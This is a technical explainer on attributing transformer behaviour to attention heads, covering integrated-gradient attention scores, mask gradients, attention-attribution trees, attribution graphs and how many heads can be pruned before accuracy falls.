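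$$\sum_{t,j} \alpha_{t,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_{t,j}} = \sum_t o_t^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial o_t} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \xi_h}.$$

The right-hand side is the mask derivative of Michel and colleagues, with $F$ in place of the loss. Hao and colleagues write the mask-gradient score in terms of attention weights when they compare it with their own score. This form equals the mask derivative as long as the product runs over all entries of the table.

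The identity also holds at every other point on the path, where all the masks in the layer equal $s$. Adding up all the entries of a head's AttAttr table therefore gives

$$\sum_{t,j} \text{Attr}_h(A)_{t,j} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \xi_h}(s, s, \dots, s)\,ds.$$

Summing a head's AttAttr scores gives its mask derivative, averaged as all the masks in the layer rise together from 0 to 1. With $m = 1$, the only point evaluated is the intact model, so the sum equals the mask derivative at that point.

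Completeness applies to the layer as a whole. If the correct label has a probability of 0.95 in the intact model and 0.90 when the layer's attention weights are set to zero, the attribution entries for all the heads in that layer add up to 0.05.

The shared path is essential. If only one head's weights rose from zero while the other heads stayed at full strength, its entries would, by completeness, add up to the exact effect of zero-ablating that head, which one extra forward pass can measure. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020), another early application of integrated gradients to attention weights, describes its path as simulating the pruning of a specific head. Such a path can show how the effect of an ablation divides among the links, but if the other heads stay fixed, its total gives no information beyond the ablation's result.

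The published scores still differ at $m = 1$. The mask-gradient score uses the loss, takes absolute values and covers the whole table, whereas AttAttr uses a probability, keeps the sign and takes the largest entry. The slope of the probability is the slope of the loss times $-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. When $p = 0.01$ for a text, its probability slope is therefore one hundredth the size of its loss slope.

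### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose two heads in the same layer both copy the answer to the output, and either one is enough. A simple formula for this is

$$F = 1 - (1 - \xi_1)(1 - \xi_2),$$

which is 1 if at least one mask is 1, and 0 if both are 0. The derivative with respect to $\xi_1$ is $1 - \xi_2$. In the intact model $\xi_2$ is 1, so the mask gradient is 0. Removing head 1 alone also changes nothing. The same is true of head 2, so both methods rank the two heads as worthless, and anyone who deleted every head with a score of zero would lose the behaviour altogether.

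On AttAttr's path, both masks equal $s$ and the derivative is $1 - s$, so each head gets

$$\int_0^1 (1 - s)\,ds = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The two scores of 0.5 add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both heads. The 20-step sum gives each head 0.475 because it uses the slope at the end of each step that is closer to the intact model. Using the slope at the middle of each step would give exactly 0.5.

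The score of 1/2 is also each head's average contribution when both heads start switched off and are turned on in random order. Whichever comes first restores the whole output, and the other adds nothing. A head's average contribution over all possible orders is called its Shapley value. It equals the result of integrating from 0 to 1 whenever $F$ is a sum of products in which no mask appears twice in the same product. A real transformer doesn't have this form, so the two can differ.

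Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They contrast it with an AND gate, where the model needs both inputs, and an ADDER gate, where the contributions add up. For two heads, the score of each is:

| Arrangement | $F$ | Slope, both heads on | Ablating one head | Slope, both heads off | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
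| OR | $1-(1-\xi_1)(1-\xi_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| AND | $\xi_1\xi_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| ADDER | $(\xi_1+\xi_2)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The slopes fit the analysis by Chen and colleagues. Gradient estimates that start from the intact model miss OR gates completely, and those that start from the corrupted run miss AND gates completely, while integration misses neither type.

But AttAttr also gives the same score in all three cases. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but someone pruning heads needs to know which case applies, because one of the two heads can be removed without loss only in the OR case. Pruning by AttAttr scores tends to keep both heads even then. Recomputing the scores after each removal helps with either method. In the OR case, removing head 2 raises head 1's mask gradient from 0 to 1 and its integrated score from 1/2 to 1. Guo and Sheridan criticize both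 scores as computed once and liable to become outdated as pruning proceeds, although Michel and colleagues' public script recomputes the mask gradient between rounds.

If head 1 is in layer 3 and head 2 is in layer 7, with the same formula for $F$, AttAttr scores both heads 0. It handles one layer at a time, so layer 7 stays fully on while layer 3's weights rise from zero. That means $\xi_2$ is 1 and head 1's derivative, $1 - \xi_2$, is zero along the whole path. The same happens to head 2 when layer 7's weights are scaled. Removing all of layer 3's attention doesn't change $F$, so the exact integral is zero and using more steps doesn't help. AttAttr can detect that two heads back each other up only if they are in the same layer, which is a serious limitation in a model with dozens of layers.

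Raising the masks in every layer together fixes this and gives each head 1/2 again. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) study a path of this kind in *Matryoshka attribution*, where a single number moves every component of the model between its behaviour on one prompt and its value on another. On such a path, the later heads' attention weights and values change as the earlier heads fade in, so one has to differentiate with respect to the masks at each step and can't reuse the attention tables from the intact run.

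### Zero attention as a baseline

Softmax makes each row of $A$ sum to 1, but each row of $sA$ sums to $s$, so no text could produce these weights at any point before $s = 1$. Later layers then receive unfamiliar inputs, as they do in zero ablation. But AttAttr also relies on the slopes at these points, which may reflect behaviour that the model never shows on real text.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that this can ruin integrated gradients in a large language model. The path scaled the input embeddings (the model's initial token vectors) of a whole prompt from zero to their actual values. The gradients near zero were large and dominated the integral, and most of the credit went to the earliest tokens instead of "Columbia", the word that mattered for the prediction. AttAttr changes only one layer's attention and leaves the embeddings alone, so I expect the distortion to be milder. The path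 that empties every layer at once is closer to the *Jacobian Scopes* case. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiments by taking the baseline from another prompt. When they used zeros instead, the strongest gradient methods did much worse.

The zero baseline also affects what an entry in the table means. Real attention weights sum to 1, so one link can only shrink if another grows, but AttAttr treats each weight as independent of the others. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a comma and 0.1 on a noun, and the two tokens have the same value vector. Moving attention from one to the other wouldn't change the head's output, yet AttAttr gives the comma's link nine times the score of the noun's. A large entry therefore shows that the head's output matters and that much of it arrives through that link, but not that the head has to attend there rather than somewhere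 else.

Uniform attention is an alternative baseline that keeps each row of attention weights summing to 1 along the whole path. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) integrates over the scores that go into the softmax, multiplying them by a factor that rises from 0 to 1. When the factor is 0, all the scores are equal and the head attends evenly to every available token. The method uses this path to explain a single attention weight, not the model's output, but the same path would work for scoring heads.

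With uniform attention as the baseline, a head that always averages over all tokens would score zero, even if the model couldn't do without it, because its attention never differs from the baseline. The score would also lose its link with the mask derivative. Zero attention is therefore the better baseline for deciding which heads to delete, and uniform attention is better for testing whether a head needs to pick out particular tokens.

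The scores explain only how the output differs from its value at the baseline, whichever baseline is used. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the attributions account for the prediction itself. Setting one layer's attention weights to zero may not bring the output close to zero, because the model may still reach the answer through its other layers.

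### Only the strongest link counts

Completeness and the link with the mask derivative both hold for the sum of a head's table, but Hao and colleagues' head score uses the maximum. Here are three invented heads on one text:

| Head | Entries in the table | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one of 0.10, the rest 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | fifty of 0.01, the rest 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| C | one of 0.10, one of −0.30, the rest 0 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

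Head B is the most important by the sum, and head C is harmful. The maximum puts B last and ties C with A. It favours heads with one strong connection over heads with many weak ones, and it ignores any harm done by a head's other connections. Adding the maxima of different heads also no longer gives a meaningful total.

The maximum is useful for finding heads that link particular words, since one strong link may be what one is looking for. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, look for heads that help a language model choose, for example, the right German pronoun by attending to the noun it refers to. They take the largest gradient over the token pairs in such a relation, because the head only needs to attend to some part of the noun phrase. They choose these few pairs in advance, whereas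 AttAttr takes the maximum over thousands of pairs, so one stray value can set the score.

Maka and colleagues use the gradient without integrating it or multiplying it by the attention weight. They want to predict what happens when a head is forced to put 99% of its attention on the relation. A link that currently has almost no weight could be the most promising, but multiplying by the weight would push its score toward zero. Because the gradients are only a rough guide to such a large change, they then make the change for the top-ranked candidates and measure the accuracy directly. This two-stage search cut the computation by more than 96%.

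*Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction* (2023) sums the contributions instead. It applies integrated gradients to the attention layer's output, sums over positions and each head's share of the coordinates, and uses a statistical test across proteins to identify heads with consistently positive relevance. Summing preserves completeness and the sign. But as with the gates of Lu and colleagues, this division into heads is valid only before the output projection.

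### Twenty passes per layer

AttAttr needs $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes for each layer. For BERT-base, with 12 layers and 20 steps, that is 240 of each per text, whereas the mask gradient needs one of each. Ablating all 144 heads one by one takes 145 forward passes. Counting the backward passes, AttAttr takes about three to five times as much arithmetic as these exact ablations.

Single-head ablation takes more compute as the number of heads per layer grows, while the compute for AttAttr stays the same. At 20 steps, AttAttr becomes faster somewhere between 40 and 60 heads per layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so single-head ablation is still faster there. Reusing the results of the layers below speeds up both methods about equally. The reason to use AttAttr in models of this size is therefore that it scores every link and gives some credit to heads that back each other up within a layer,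 which single-head ablation doesn't do.

The method was fast enough to be practical for BERT. Hao and colleagues report about one second for a 128-token text on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, so 200 texts take a little over three minutes. The 20 scaled copies are independent, so they can run as one batch if there is enough memory.

Raising all layers together detects backups better and takes less compute, since 20 forward and 20 backward passes cover the whole model. Expected gradients, a variant that Arora and colleagues also test, can reduce the compute further. It takes the slope at one random point on the path for each text, which needs a single backward pass. Over many texts, these slopes average out to the integral, and the total compute is about the same as for the mask gradient. This works for the sum but not for the maximum, because the largest of 16,384 noisy entries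 tends to be one that the noise has pushed up, and averaging over more texts doesn't remove that bias.

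## What is an attention-attribution tree?

An attention-attribution tree is a diagram, for one input, of the token-to-token links that carried information to the prediction and the layer in which each link acted. For that input, it shows what each head moved and where, which a list of head scores for a whole task leaves out. Hao and colleagues build the tree from AttAttr scores, so it needs no further runs of the model once those scores exist.

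The trees are for BERT classifiers, which put a special classification token in front of the text and predict the label from that token's vector after the last layer. Information from the words must reach this token by then to affect the label, and the tree shows roughly how it gets there.

### From scores to a tree

The first step adds up the AttAttr tables of all the heads in a layer $l$:

$$a^l_{i,j} = \sum_h \text{Attr}_h(A^l)_{i,j}.$$

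Token $i$ is the one that attends, so information flows from $j$ to $i$.

A 128-token text has 16,256 links between different tokens in each layer, or nearly 200,000 in the 12 layers of BERT-base, so almost all of them have to go. Hao and colleagues want a tree with a large total attribution and few links. If $E^l$ is the set of links it keeps in layer $l$, their objective is

$$\text{Tree} = \arg\max_{\{E^l\}} \; \sum_l \sum_{(i,j)\in E^l} a^l_{i,j} \;-\; \lambda \sum_l |E^l|, \qquad E^l \subset \Bigl\{(i,j) : \frac{a^l_{i,j}}{\max a^l} > \tau\Bigr\}.$$

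Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each link, and $\tau$ rules out links that are too weak compared with the strongest one in their layer. If the links didn't have to form a tree, one could keep every permitted link that scores above $\lambda$. The tree requirement makes the choices depend on each other, and Hao and colleagues avoid the resulting search with a greedy heuristic, which adds links as it goes and never revisits a choice. The heuristic doesn't use $\lambda$, so only $\tau$ controls the size of the tree. They set $\tau$ to 0.4 in every layer except the last, where they set it to 0 because almost all links into the classification token have positive scores.

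The top of the tree is the token that received the most attribution from other tokens, summed over all layers. The algorithm then works downward from the second-last layer to the first. Each token is in one of three states: NotAppear (not in the tree), Appear (in the tree with nothing below it yet) or Fixed (in the tree with at least one token below it). When a link that passed the threshold runs from a NotAppear token to one already in the tree, the algorithm adds the link, marks the new token Appear and marks the one above it Fixed. More tokens can still be attached below a Fixed token, so in the published pseudocode the difference between Appear and Fixed never affects which links are added. Finally, the algorithm connects every token in the tree to the classification token.

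Here is an invented three-layer classifier that labels the phrase "never a dull moment" as positive. Links missing from the table score zero.

| Layer | Link | Score | Share of layer's maximum | Passes 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | dull → moment | 0.20 | 100% | yes |
| 2 | never → moment | 0.10 | 50% | yes |
| 2 | a → dull | 0.03 | 15% | no |
| 1 | never → dull | 0.15 | 100% | yes |
| 1 | a → dull | 0.07 | 47% | yes |
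| 1 | a → moment | 0.02 | 13% | no |

"Moment" collects 0.32 and "dull" 0.25, so "moment" goes on top. (The example leaves the classification token out of the running. The pseudocode has no such rule, and that token could easily win, because in the last layer no other token's links can affect the label.) In layer 2 the algorithm hangs "dull" and "never" under "moment". In layer 1 the strongest link runs from "never" to "dull", but "never" is already in the tree, so the algorithm skips it and adds only "a":

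```
moment
├── dull       layer 2, 0.20
│   └── a      layer 1, 0.07
└── never      layer 2, 0.10
```

It then connects all four words to the classification token. Strictly speaking, the result is no longer a tree, since "dull", "never" and "a" now each lead to two nodes.

The three links add up to 0.37. Replacing "never → moment" with "never → dull" would raise the total to 0.42 with the same number of links, so the new tree would score better on the objective for any $\lambda$. It would also explain the prediction better, since the phrase is positive only because "never" reverses "dull". The greedy method does not find this tree because it attaches each word in the highest layer where it can, even if a stronger link exists in a lower layer.

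The threshold is relative to each layer, so a link of 0.07 passes in layer 1 of the example but would fail in layer 2, where the cutoff is 0.08. The pseudocode updates the states in the middle of a layer, so a token that has just entered the tree can collect another one in the same layer. Information can't cross two links in one layer, because a head reads every token's vector as it was before the layer began. An implementation should therefore decide which tokens can collect others before it starts each layer.

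### What the trees of BERT look like

Hao and colleagues show one tree from MNLI and one from SST-2. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and SST-2 is a dataset of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. In the MNLI example, an entailment, the low layers mostly link words within a sentence, and information gathers at "supplement" in one sentence and "extra" in the other. Information from "add something extra", which means much the same as "supplement", then flows to that word, and from there everything flows to the classification token. In the SST-2 example, information from "seldom has a movie so closely" gathers at "has", information from "the spirit of a man and his work" gathers at "spirit", and the two are combined at the verb "matched".

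The first tree makes sense as an account of how BERT could recognise the entailment. The second is harder to judge because it isn't obvious why "has" should be a collecting point. Even a tree that matches a reader's understanding of the sentence may be wrong about how the model processes it.

Hao and colleagues also measured the distance between linked tokens in each layer across many trees, which they call the receptive field. For MNLI, the links were fairly short in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and longer in the top three. For SST-2, the distance rose steadily with depth. They conclude that on sentence pairs, BERT tends to encode each sentence locally first and then match the two.

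This is plausible, but the algorithm can produce some of the pattern. In the example above, the layer 1 links that passed the threshold span two words ("never" to "dull") and one word ("a" to "dull"). The tree drops the longer link because "never" is already higher in the tree, so layer 1 looks more local than it is. Measuring distances over all the links that pass the threshold, before building the tree, would avoid this problem.

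To check that links with large scores contribute more, Hao and colleagues removed whole heads from each layer in order of attribution. Removing the top two per layer, 24 of BERT's 144 heads, drastically reduced accuracy, while removing heads by their average attention weight had a weaker effect. This supports the scores, but it is an imprecise test of links because removing a head cuts thousands of them. A more precise test would cut only the links in a tree and compare the effect with cutting the same number of other links in the same layers.

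### Inserting the highest-scoring words into other texts

Hao and colleagues also used the scores to attack the model. From 3,000 inputs, they extracted the word patterns with the largest attributions in any layer, each shorter than five tokens. They inserted these into other inputs at the same relative position and in the same sentence of the pair. For SST-2, they excluded words with obvious emotional meaning. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of MNLI's entailment pairs cut accuracy on those pairs from 82.87% to 0.80%, and the next two patterns cut it to 1.83% and 2.99%. The most damaging patterns for the other MNLI classes cut accuracy from 84.94% to 34.17% on contradiction pairs and from 82.00% to 34.77% on neutral pairs.

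Words that AttAttr picks out in one text can influence the model's predictions on many others. According to Hao and colleagues, the entailment class is weak because the model relies heavily on matching words between the two sentences, and an extra unmatched word disrupts the matching.

The drop is less impressive than it looks, however, because the test counts the original label as correct even though the text has changed. A sentence that entails "she helps her brother" may well not entail "she helps her brother with math", in which case a model is right to stop predicting entailment. Results on RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, are consistent with this. The best pattern lowered accuracy on entailment examples from 72.60% to 9.59%, but on non-entailment examples only from 65.65% to 59.54%. Changed meaning can't explain every drop, though. Inserting "remove" and the word fragment "fies" shouldn't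 turn a bad film review into a good one, yet it lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 91.82% to 72.20%. The reported comparison is with unmodified inputs, so it also doesn't show how much random words of the same length would lower accuracy.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the trees are accurate. The patterns come from the strongest individual links, without the tree algorithm, and an inserted word can affect the prediction through any head or feed-forward layer. The attack could therefore work just as well if the tree showed the wrong route.

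### What a tree leaves out

For someone studying heads, the most serious loss of information comes in the first step, which sums the scores over heads. The sum hides which heads contributed to each link, and their scores can cancel. If one head contributes +0.20 and another −0.18, the total is 0.02 and the link probably disappears, although both heads matter. The separate tables for each head exist before the sum, so a researcher can easily use them to find the main contributors to each link and check for large scores of opposite sign.

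The parts of the model that AttAttr doesn't score are harder to add back to the tree. It omits the feed-forward layers, which may make the decisive change to a token's vector between two links, and the residual stream, which carries the vector upward even if no head changes it. These routes also stay active at AttAttr's zero baseline, and *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) argues that this can add offsets to the scores.

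Because each token enters only once, a tree also can't show a token that feeds several others. In the example, "never" feeds both "dull" and "moment", but the tree can include only one of these links. Negations and names are often useful in several places, so this is a serious fault in the sentences one would want to explain. A graph with all four links that passed the threshold would be almost as easy to read.

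Finally, scores from different layers aren't parts of a single total, because AttAttr scales one layer at a time. If a word's influence passes through a link in layer 1 and then another in layer 2, both links can get full credit for it, and the sum that selects the top token counts it twice. Scaling all layers together would give a single total. However, *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021), which interprets AttAttr as scaling all layers together, warns that this may distort the gradients for links in lower layers, because those layers normally determine the attention weights of the higher ones.

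### Later graphs

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also work from the top down, but they include feed-forward layers and the residual stream and let a token feed any number of others. They start from the vector that produces the prediction and keep each incoming contribution whose importance exceeds a threshold, then repeat this for the vectors those contributions came from. If a vector $y$ is the sum of contributions $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ is its share of the total proximity, where

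$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\bigl(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\bigr)$$

and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. For $y = (3, 1)$ with contributions $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the proximities are 3 and 1, so the importances are 0.75 and 0.25. The method scores each head's contribution separately before combining them. It needs one forward pass and no gradients. On a batch of 50 prompts of the John-and-Mary type it took 5 seconds, against 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching.

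Though fast to compute, the token scores from these routes are never negative and don't depend on the choice of output token, as Chen, Plaat and van Stein point out in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026). The scores show where a vector came from, whereas an AttAttr link shows whether it helped the correct label. The paper's own method, UNPACK, also needs only a forward pass, but it gives signed credit for a chosen output and tracks whether a contribution entered a head through its queries, keys or values. However, it gave first-layer components high credit on every prompt, even those that didn't contain the task. Ferrando and Voita had a similar problem with heads that appeared in nearly every route, which they removed by subtracting the results for contrasting prompts. An attribution tree would benefit from the same comparison, since a link that supports the label in one text may do so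 in every text.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build an attribution graph for one prompt whose nodes are instead features, input tokens and possible outputs. The features come from a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers. It has a large set of features, but few are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning. The weight of a link between two features is the source feature's activation multiplied by the gradient of the target feature's input with respect to that activation. The calculation holds attention weights and normalisation constant, which makes the path between the features linear. The gradient is therefore exact within this simplified model, and curvature causes no error.

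But the simplified model may not work the same way as the original. When features replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add correction terms to each graph that restore the original output exactly, and they test the graph's predictions by changing features in the original model. The graphs are also far larger than a BERT tree. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

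The first attribution graphs repeated the tree's mistake of summing over attention heads. They also held the attention weights constant, so they couldn't explain why a head attended where it did. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the original graph showed little more than a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output. Kamath and colleagues split each link into "head loadings", the amounts that individual heads contribute, and found that a small set of heads produced the link from "Sally". They then broke those heads' attention scores down into pairs of features, which showed that the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To keep the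 number of possible paths manageable, they place features at every layer so that each link crosses only one attention layer, but links through the feed-forward layers are then no longer linear.

Attribution graphs of this kind are now widely used. Anthropic supported an open-source library for making them, *circuit-tracer*. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another library for training the features and building the graphs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts images. Newer work also uses graphs whose nodes are whole token vectors, as in Hao and colleagues' trees. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses one to study how models combine evidence from retrieved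 documents, and *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) replaces the greedy choice of links with a maximum-flow calculation, which can divide a token's influence among several routes.

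## How many heads can be pruned in the order the scores give?

Published results range from about 10% of a model's heads to about 70%, and much of the difference comes from the task. Models often still perform well after heavy pruning when they only have to pick a label or a short answer, but removing 12% to 15% of heads can halve accuracy when they have to write out solutions to maths problems. The evidence comes from pruning curves, which plot performance as heads are removed in order from the lowest score to the highest.

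### The first curves

Michel and colleagues pruned two models, removing 10% of the heads at a time. The first, an English-to-French translation model with 288 heads, had a BLEU score of 36.05 before pruning (BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100). The second was BERT, with 144 heads, trained to classify the sentence pairs of MNLI. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without a noticeable effect, but performance fell sharply beyond that. BERT could lose more heads on smaller tasks, up to 60% on the film reviews of SST-2 and 50% on judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences are paraphrases.

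The 20% for translation covers parts of the model that differ widely in how many heads they can lose. An encoder reads the English text, a decoder writes the French, and encoder-decoder attention carries information from one to the other. When Michel and colleagues pruned each kind of attention separately, removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the translations, which makes sense because the decoder has no other access to the source text. Cutting the last encoder-decoder layer to its single best head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points. Removing 80% of the heads from either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention left BLEU around 30, so the translations were clearly worse but still usable.

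### Why the gradient order beat single-head ablation

Michel and colleagues also pruned heads in order of their single-head ablation scores, starting with those whose removal least reduced BLEU or accuracy. The mask-gradient order gave better pruning curves. This is surprising, because ablation measures what the gradient only estimates, and the ablation order had the unfair advantage of using scores from the same test data as the curves.

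The paper doesn't explain the result, but single-head ablation is exact only when every other head is present. By the time BERT has lost 40% of its heads, some 57 others are missing. Take the idealised case from the discussion of the mask gradient, where training has reached a minimum and the model's probabilities match the data. If $d_h$ is the mask derivative of head $h$ on one text, removing a set $S$ of heads raises the average loss, to second order, by

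$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{h\in S} d_h\Bigr)^2\Bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{h\in S}\mathbb{E}[d_h^2] + \sum_{\substack{h<k\\ h,k\in S}}\mathbb{E}[d_h d_k].$$

The first sum on the right adds up the effects of removing each head alone. The second contains the interactions, which are large when two heads change the loss in the same direction on the same texts. For example, if ten heads have identical derivatives with a root mean square of 0.1, removing any one of them raises the loss by 0.005, but removing all ten raises it by 0.5, ten times the sum of the individual effects. No interaction can exceed the product of the two heads' root mean squares, so heads with small derivatives also interact weakly. Since $I_h$ measures the typical size of $d_h$, pruning from the bottom of its ranking limits both the interactions and the individual effects.

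In this idealised case, exact ablation would give the same protection if its effect were measured by the loss, but BLEU and accuracy are much coarser measures. Suppose a classifier is right whenever its margin (the correct label's logit minus the other label's) is above zero. On some text the margin is 3, heads A and B each contribute 2 to it, and heads C and D each contribute 0.1. Removing any one head leaves the answer right, so all four tie on accuracy. Removing A and B together lowers the margin to −1, which makes the answer wrong. The loss here is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, and its mask derivatives are about −0.095 for A and B and −0.005 for C and D. Pruning in gradient order therefore removes C and D first, which leaves the answer right.

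In the translation experiments, removing a single encoder self-attention head changed BLEU significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and half of those changes were improvements. BLEU barely distinguishes the other 88, so their order is mostly noise.

Normalising the scores within each layer probably helped too. Dividing a layer's scores by their Euclidean length guarantees that the top head in a layer of $H$ heads scores at least $1/\sqrt{H}$, so every layer tends to keep at least one head until late, and most layers in both models needed only one. The ablation order, by contrast, can remove all of a layer's heads early. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gradients rank heads better than interventions do. A fairer comparison would rank heads by the change in loss, with the same normalisation.

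A similar problem affects the comparison by Hao and colleagues, who pruned BERT's heads on four tasks. They ranked the heads by AttAttr, by the mask gradient and by the change in accuracy when each head was removed, all using 200 held-out examples. Pruning by AttAttr worked much better than pruning by the change in accuracy, but accuracy on 200 examples can change only in steps of half a percentage point, so many of the 144 heads must have tied in the accuracy ranking.

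AttAttr did about as well as the mask gradient over most of the range. The gap was clearest on MNLI with a tenth of the heads left, where accuracy was about 60% with AttAttr's order and about 40% with the mask gradient's. MNLI has three labels, so 40% is little better than guessing, and few people would deploy a model at 60%. The gap suggests that AttAttr was better at choosing the last 14 or so heads to keep, but that probably doesn't justify 20 forward and 20 backward passes per layer for someone who intends to stop pruning long before that point.

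### Scoring once or after every removal

One-shot pruning computes the scores on the intact model and removes heads in that fixed order. Iterative pruning removes some heads, recomputes the scores on what is left, and repeats. Some papers also use "iterative" for removing heads in steps from a fixed ranking. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) did this with OPT-66B, removing 10% of its 4,608 heads at a time and measuring accuracy after each step.

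Rescoring matters most when two heads can each compensate for the other's removal, because pruning by a fixed ranking can remove both. Rescoring after every 10% of heads pruned reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, since both heads can still fall in the same batch.

Rescoring takes more computation when fewer heads are removed at a time. For a model with 1,024 heads, removing 10% at a time takes about ten rounds of scoring, which is still little computation. Rescoring after every removal takes 1,024 rounds of forward and backward passes. This is two to three times the arithmetic of ablating every head once, though the later rounds take less if the software actually deletes the heads. Repeating the ablations after each removal would take 524,800 runs per text.

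Greedy-Gnorm rescores after every removal. Guo and Sheridan report these stopping points, and their parameter counts give the number of heads removed:

| Model | Task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | sentiment of financial texts | 117 of 144 | 96.82% | 90.08% |
| RoBERTa | sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.80% | 86.40% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | identifying a text's language | 105 of 144 | 99.73% | 90.97% |
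| ALBERT | MNLI | 3 of 12 | 84.48% | 77.76% |

ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 layers, so removing one of its heads removes it from every layer. The RoBERTa result is impressive because the model lost only 1.4 points with 64% of its heads removed. The other results are less impressive. XLM-RoBERTa's accuracy fell by less than 9 points, but its error rate rose from 0.27% to 9.03%, which is 33 times as many mistakes.

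Greedy-Gnorm beat random removal in most cases, and reversing its order made accuracy collapse quickly, so its scores carry information about which heads matter. Guo and Sheridan could isolate the effect of rescoring with one extra curve per model, showing accuracy when heads are pruned in a fixed order based on the same score.

### Long answers fail first

Bansal and colleagues applied the mask-gradient score to OPT-66B, a much larger model than BERT. They chose this score because ablating 4,608 heads one by one on every dataset would have taken too much compute. Average accuracy on 14 tasks hardly changed until they had removed about 70% of the heads. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward networks together lowered accuracy by 5 points when the prompt contained no worked examples. On two of the tasks, accuracy without examples was higher with 70% of the heads removed, which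 is a reason to doubt how much those two tests measure.

The tasks were mostly questions with a few fixed options. Pruning can do much more damage when the model has to write out its answer. In *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, Liu and Liu (2025) removed a quarter of the heads of Llama-3.1-8B with several methods, including LLM-Pruner, a 2023 method that estimates importance from gradients. With LLM-Pruner, accuracy on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, fell only from 77.58% to 77.03%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model solves in writing, it fell from 49.66% to 2.58%.

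Liu and Liu attribute the difference between written tasks to the length of the answers. A GSM8K solution often takes up to 256 tokens, while the model usually finishes a trivia answer within 16. Each token can introduce an error, so a small loss of quality per token can become a large loss per answer. If each token were right with probability 0.99 and a single error spoiled the answer, 85% of 16-token answers would be correct but only 8% of 256-token ones. This exaggerates the effect, because real solutions can recover from some errors.

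The paper's own method removes the queries and keys in the top eight layers without scoring heads, so that each token keeps only its own value vector, and rescales the result. It scored 36.16% on GSM8K, but only 1.29% without the rescaling. These results don't show that depth is a better guide than a head score, because the method depends on rescaling and also keeps the value and output matrices that LLM-Pruner deletes. The success of rescaling suggests that some of the damage from pruning comes from changing the size of the vectors that later layers receive, which no choice of heads can fully avoid.

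Mishra measured the fall on GSM8K in more detail, in two models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model and two ordinary instruction-following models. The table gives the point at which accuracy reached half its original value:

| Model | Heads | Accuracy before pruning | Heads removed at half accuracy | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 336 | 62.7% | 40 | 11.9% |
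| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 336 | 70.7% | 44 | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 784 | 65.3% | 118 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 784 | 93.3% | 118 | 15.1% |

Accuracy stayed near its original level as heads were removed, then dropped sharply. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models the drop was so steep that a coarse sweep missed it, and Mishra had to remove heads one at a time to see the slope. A curve in steps of 10%, as in the early work, would have one point every 34 heads and could easily miss the drop. The models kept producing answers in the right format as accuracy fell, so the failure was in the reasoning.

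These operating points come from 150 problems and one sample of scoring data, so the exact head counts are uncertain. The order came from mean ablation, measured by the loss on the written reasoning, not from gradients. A different order could change how many heads can be removed before accuracy collapses. Ranking heads by the size of their weights did far worse, leaving the first model with only 1.2% accuracy after the same 40 removals. The result also depended heavily on which tokens were used to compute the loss.

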